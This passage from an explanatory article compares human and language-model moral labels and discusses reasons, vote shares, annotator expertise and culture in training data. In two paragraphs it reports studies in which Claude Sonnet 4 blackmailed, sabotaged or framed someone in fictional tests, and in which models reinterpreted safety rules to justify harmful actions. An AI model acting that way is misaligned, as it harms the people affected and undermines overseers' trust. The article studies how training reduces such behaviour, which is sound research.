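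The same shift appears throughout the duty part. People's most common choice was "irrelevant", at 37.9%, while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. Several models even chose "morally wrong" when someone declined to walk the dog because they had walked him yesterday. In everyday morality, people and models both cited harm most often, but the commercial models cited respect more than people did (25.7% against 18.4%), and people cited promises and truthfulness more often than the models did.

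A model's verdicts were a poor guide to its reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the human mix than Claude's was.

### Why a missing reason could matter in training

The label on the toll-booth scenario records only that the excuse is unreasonable. From many such rows, a model could learn that an excuse fails when it has no bearing on the duty, or that it fails when it mentions wrongdoing. Both rules fit the training data but lead to different verdicts on new cases. A driver who won't pay the toll because the car belongs to their sister has an innocent but irrelevant excuse, which a model that had learned the second rule might accept. The same model might reject the excuse of someone who can't drive their mother to the airport because they lost their licence for drink-driving, even though that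 is an excellent reason not to drive.

A model's moral verdict can match people's on one case and differ when a detail changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares moral ratings by people and by GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Both approved of a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the researchers changed the ending to "buying food for their children", the average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, but the model's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

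Training experiments also suggest that reasons affect what a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by attachment to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of the cheese preferences, which were consistent with either value. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

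*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on safety. In fictional tests that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted similar temptations lowered this rate only to 15%. Using conversations in which the assistant also tended to discuss its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%. These conversations came from a different prompt and may have been better in other ways too, so the explicit reasons may not account for all of the additional improvement.

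Making rules more detailed can provide some of the benefit of explaining them. Li and colleagues looked for cases in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. With one model, this happened 20% of the time after training on bare rules, 12% after training on rules with many sub-rules, and 2% after training on rules with explanations. Developers who can't agree on the explanations could still benefit from adding sub-rules.

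### How much the differences in reasons prove

People also disagree about reasons. In everyday morality, the overlap between two people is 0.420 and the overlap between a person and a model is 0.350. In the duty part, the figures are 0.265 and 0.235. People therefore disagree with each other almost as much as they disagree with models. A single act can be harmful, disrespectful and a broken promise at once, and annotators may tick whichever aspect they notice first. The shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference between people and models, because it is consistently in one direction.

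The human judgements in the comparison also come from only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background. In one scenario, every annotator who judged it thought that a seller deserves good publicity from a customer for selling him a nice truck. The commercial models gave a different label, and many people would agree with that label.

A stated reason also need not be what produced the verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examines 13 models and finds that they nearly always justify themselves in the language of high moral principle, whatever the dilemma. In some of them, the justification didn't match the chosen action. Machidon and colleagues accept this point and treat the ticks only as the reasons a model expresses. A model that ticks "morally wrong" at the toll booth might handle the sister's car well. For training, though, a reason's quality matters more than its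 origin, so a good explanation in the response column can teach a model something even if the labeller thought of it after choosing the label.

The biggest gap is that Machidon and colleagues did not train a model on their labels. If a dataset stores only verdicts, a person and a model that reach the same verdict for different reasons produce identical rows, and training on either has the same effect. The labeller's reasons can affect training only where the verdicts differ or where the dataset also stores the reasons. About 11% of the commercial models' verdicts differed from the human majority, and a consistent bias in those rows could still lead a model trained on them to learn a wrong rule.

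A direct test would train one model on verdicts and another on verdicts with reasons, then compare them on altered scenarios like the one about the sister's car. *Less Is Moral* (2026) comes close with a classifier that learned which words support each label. In one example, the classifier used phrases such as "her team" to reach the correct label, loyalty, while a version without this extra training chose authority. But the paper selected its examples from cases where the extra training had helped, so they don't measure its overall benefit.

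### What a majority label discards

A majority label also drops the votes of everyone who disagreed. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) keeps those votes in its Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that supplied part of ETHICS. The dilemmas have an average of 32 human verdicts, each with a written reason. To stop models from recalling the forum, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell the posts in neutral language and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognized as forum posts afterwards.

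They then asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. The best GPT models differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points, and a mixed panel of models by 22. The gap was small where at least 90% of people agreed, but grew to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel where people were almost evenly split. On an even split, a 34-point gap means the model gave the same verdict about 84% of the time. The best GPT models included GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, which are now old, so current models may be less one-sided.

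The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, and the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

These results limit what a good agreement score can show. Many dataset makers use filters that leave mostly clear cases for testing, and a model that matches people on those cases may look like a reliable labeller.

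Storing the votes avoids part of the problem. Suppose 17 of 32 people call an action wrong. A majority label would be "wrong", exactly as if all 32 had agreed. A developer who has already paid for the votes can instead store the share $p$ = 17/32, or 0.53, at no extra cost. To train a classifier that predicts the probability $q$ that an action is wrong, the developer can then use the loss

$$L = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

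which is lowest when $q = p$. The classifier learns that opinion on this action is divided. With the majority label, $p$ becomes 1, and training pushes $q$ towards 1, as it would for an unprovoked assault.

A chatbot is harder to train this way because each SFT row needs a single response, even when only 53% of judgements favour refusal. That response could explain both views. Russo and colleagues generated answers that combined several value profiles and asked 100 people to compare them with ordinary answers. Participants rated the combined answers as more pluralistic but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons. When the choice is between helping and refusing, someone still has to decide how much disagreement is enough to change the answer.

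Estimating vote shares also takes more than the usual three votes. If 60% of people would call an action wrong, at least two of three people picked at random will call it acceptable about 35% of the time. Ten votes give a better estimate but cost more than three times as much, so it makes sense to buy them only for items on which the first few labellers disagree.

Models may be able to imitate the spread of human opinion more cheaply. Before each verdict, Russo and colleagues gave a model a few values, drawn at random according to how often people mention them on that topic. This cut the average gap from human opinion from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The 5-point gap is surprisingly low, because two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about ten points by chance. Answering at random would also do well on those dilemmas.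 The result for 300 new dilemmas, where the gap fell from 24 points to 11, is easier to believe. The method changes only the prompt, so it is unclear how well a model would learn from labels produced this way.

### What does expertise add?

Expert labels cost far more than crowd labels, but "expert" can mean several things. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) compares how well three experts, two students and five language models spot moralizing in 150 German passages. Moralizing means using a moral value to support a demand, such as a call to stop eating meat because animals suffer. The study tests how well people and models recognize moral language rather than how well they make moral judgements, since nobody had to decide whether the demand was right.

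The experts agreed with one another more than any other group did. Students marked 23% to 24% of the passages as moralizing, experts an average of 38%, and models 59%, so a typical student and a typical model must disagree on at least a third of the passages. This is evidence that students and models do not share an everyday idea of moralizing, even though the students' labels were closer to the models' than the experts' labels were.

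The experts were the project's leader and two doctoral researchers who had worked on it for more than a year. The project defines moralizing more broadly than everyday usage does, and people who have worked with a definition for that long should apply it consistently. Their agreement shows that they had learned the same rule, which is useful for prescriptive labelling but isn't evidence of better moral judgement. Some of this knowledge can also go into a prompt, since detailed instructions helped the models more reliably than worked examples did. Becker and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout, Command A, Mistral Small 3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all well behind today's best models.

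Studies of moral foundations, the broad concerns such as care and loyalty, give mixed evidence on whether trained annotators are still worth paying. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) contains 16,123 Reddit comments labelled by trained annotators. An updated version of the paper reports that BERT, a small classifier fine-tuned on these labels, beat two language models, Llama 3 and Ministral, on every foundation. For care, BERT had an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for a fine-tuned Llama model and at most 0.44 for models that were only prompted. However, both language models had 8 billion parameters, so the result does not apply to large models.

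BERT also had an advantage over a prompted model because it learned from the same annotators whose majority votes it had to predict. These were undergraduates with two months of training, and the researchers had picked the final five from a pool of 27, partly for their agreement with others. A classifier can score well by repeating such a team's habits, including any odd ones.

This advantage shrinks on unfamiliar text. In *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuned classifier was best on tweets, news and Reddit comments like those it had trained on, but GPT-4o-mini did better on most new kinds of text with only a prompt. The form of the prompt mattered a great deal. On the Reddit comments, asking about all five foundations in one request gave an F1 score of 0.43 for authority, about double the 0.21 from an earlier study that asked GPT-4 about each foundation separately.

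Larger models can outperform human annotators, depending on what counts as correct. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on three collections, including the Reddit one. They estimated the correct labels with a version of the Dawid-Skene method, which accounts for each annotator's reliability, instead of using the majority vote. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral content that the method inferred, compared with 52.7% for people, but they raised more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%).

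One Reddit comment shows both tendencies. It calls a therapist's breach of confidence "immoral and extremely disrespectful", yet no human annotator marked any moral content, which is hard to defend. Claude marked all five foundations. The comment clearly involves harm and betrayal, but Claude's reason for adding sanctity, that confidentiality is sacred, is unconvincing.

Together, the studies support paying trained annotators when a developer wants a particular scheme applied to one kind of text. None tests whether a moral philosopher would give better verdicts than a careful crowdworker.

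### Whose judgement is in the label?

The moral judgements of both trained annotators and crowdworkers reflect the outlook of the place they come from. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, built the UniMoral dataset to record some of this variation. Speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, recruited through Prolific, chose between two actions in each dilemma. For part of the dataset, they also rated from 1 to 5 how relevant four ethical principles were to their decision and how much eight factors, such as emotions and the law, had influenced it.

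The ratings of principles measure relevance, which confirms that the merged dataset of Zeng and Mai turned people's reasons into verdicts they never gave.

All six groups rated virtue highly. Arabic and Hindi speakers also gave high ratings to people's rights, Spanish speakers to the good of the majority, and Russian speakers to following rules. Kumar and Jurgens report that sacred values mattered more to Hindi and Arabic speakers than to the others. But these two groups rated almost everything higher, so adjusting for each group's average changes the comparison. The averages below are calculated from the published ratings.

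| Language | Sacred values | Average of all eight factors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.46 | 3.50 | −0.04 |
| Chinese | 2.71 | 2.94 | −0.23 |
| English | 2.98 | 3.03 | −0.05 |
| Hindi | 3.83 | 3.55 | +0.28 |
| Russian | 2.51 | 2.82 | −0.31 |
| Spanish | 2.49 | 3.12 | −0.63 |

Relative to their other ratings, Hindi speakers still put more weight on sacred values than English speakers do, but Arabic speakers do not. Some of the apparent cultural difference may therefore come from how people use a five-point scale. A developer who merges ratings from several countries without checking for this could mistake a habit of giving high scores for a moral conviction.

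The dilemmas are less varied than the people who responded to them. A Llama model wrote some by imitating 16 scenarios from established psychological tests and rephrased others from English-language Reddit posts. A translation model then translated them into the other five languages. People checked the translations, but even a fluent Hindi translation of an American family quarrel keeps its American setting. The dataset records how Hindi speakers respond to such dilemmas, but may miss the ones they would have raised themselves.

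Kumar and Jurgens also tested whether models could predict a person's choice from that person's values, culture or self-description. The models scored close to chance. Across the study's four tasks, they generally did worse in Arabic and Hindi than in English. All three models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may do better.

However, a more capable model will not necessarily reflect the public's values more closely. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from most major companies with a nationally representative sample of people. The models relied on different moral foundations from the public and from one another, and these differences grew as the models became more capable. Replacing a labelling model with a newer one can therefore change the moral values reflected in a dataset, even when the written rules stay the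 same.
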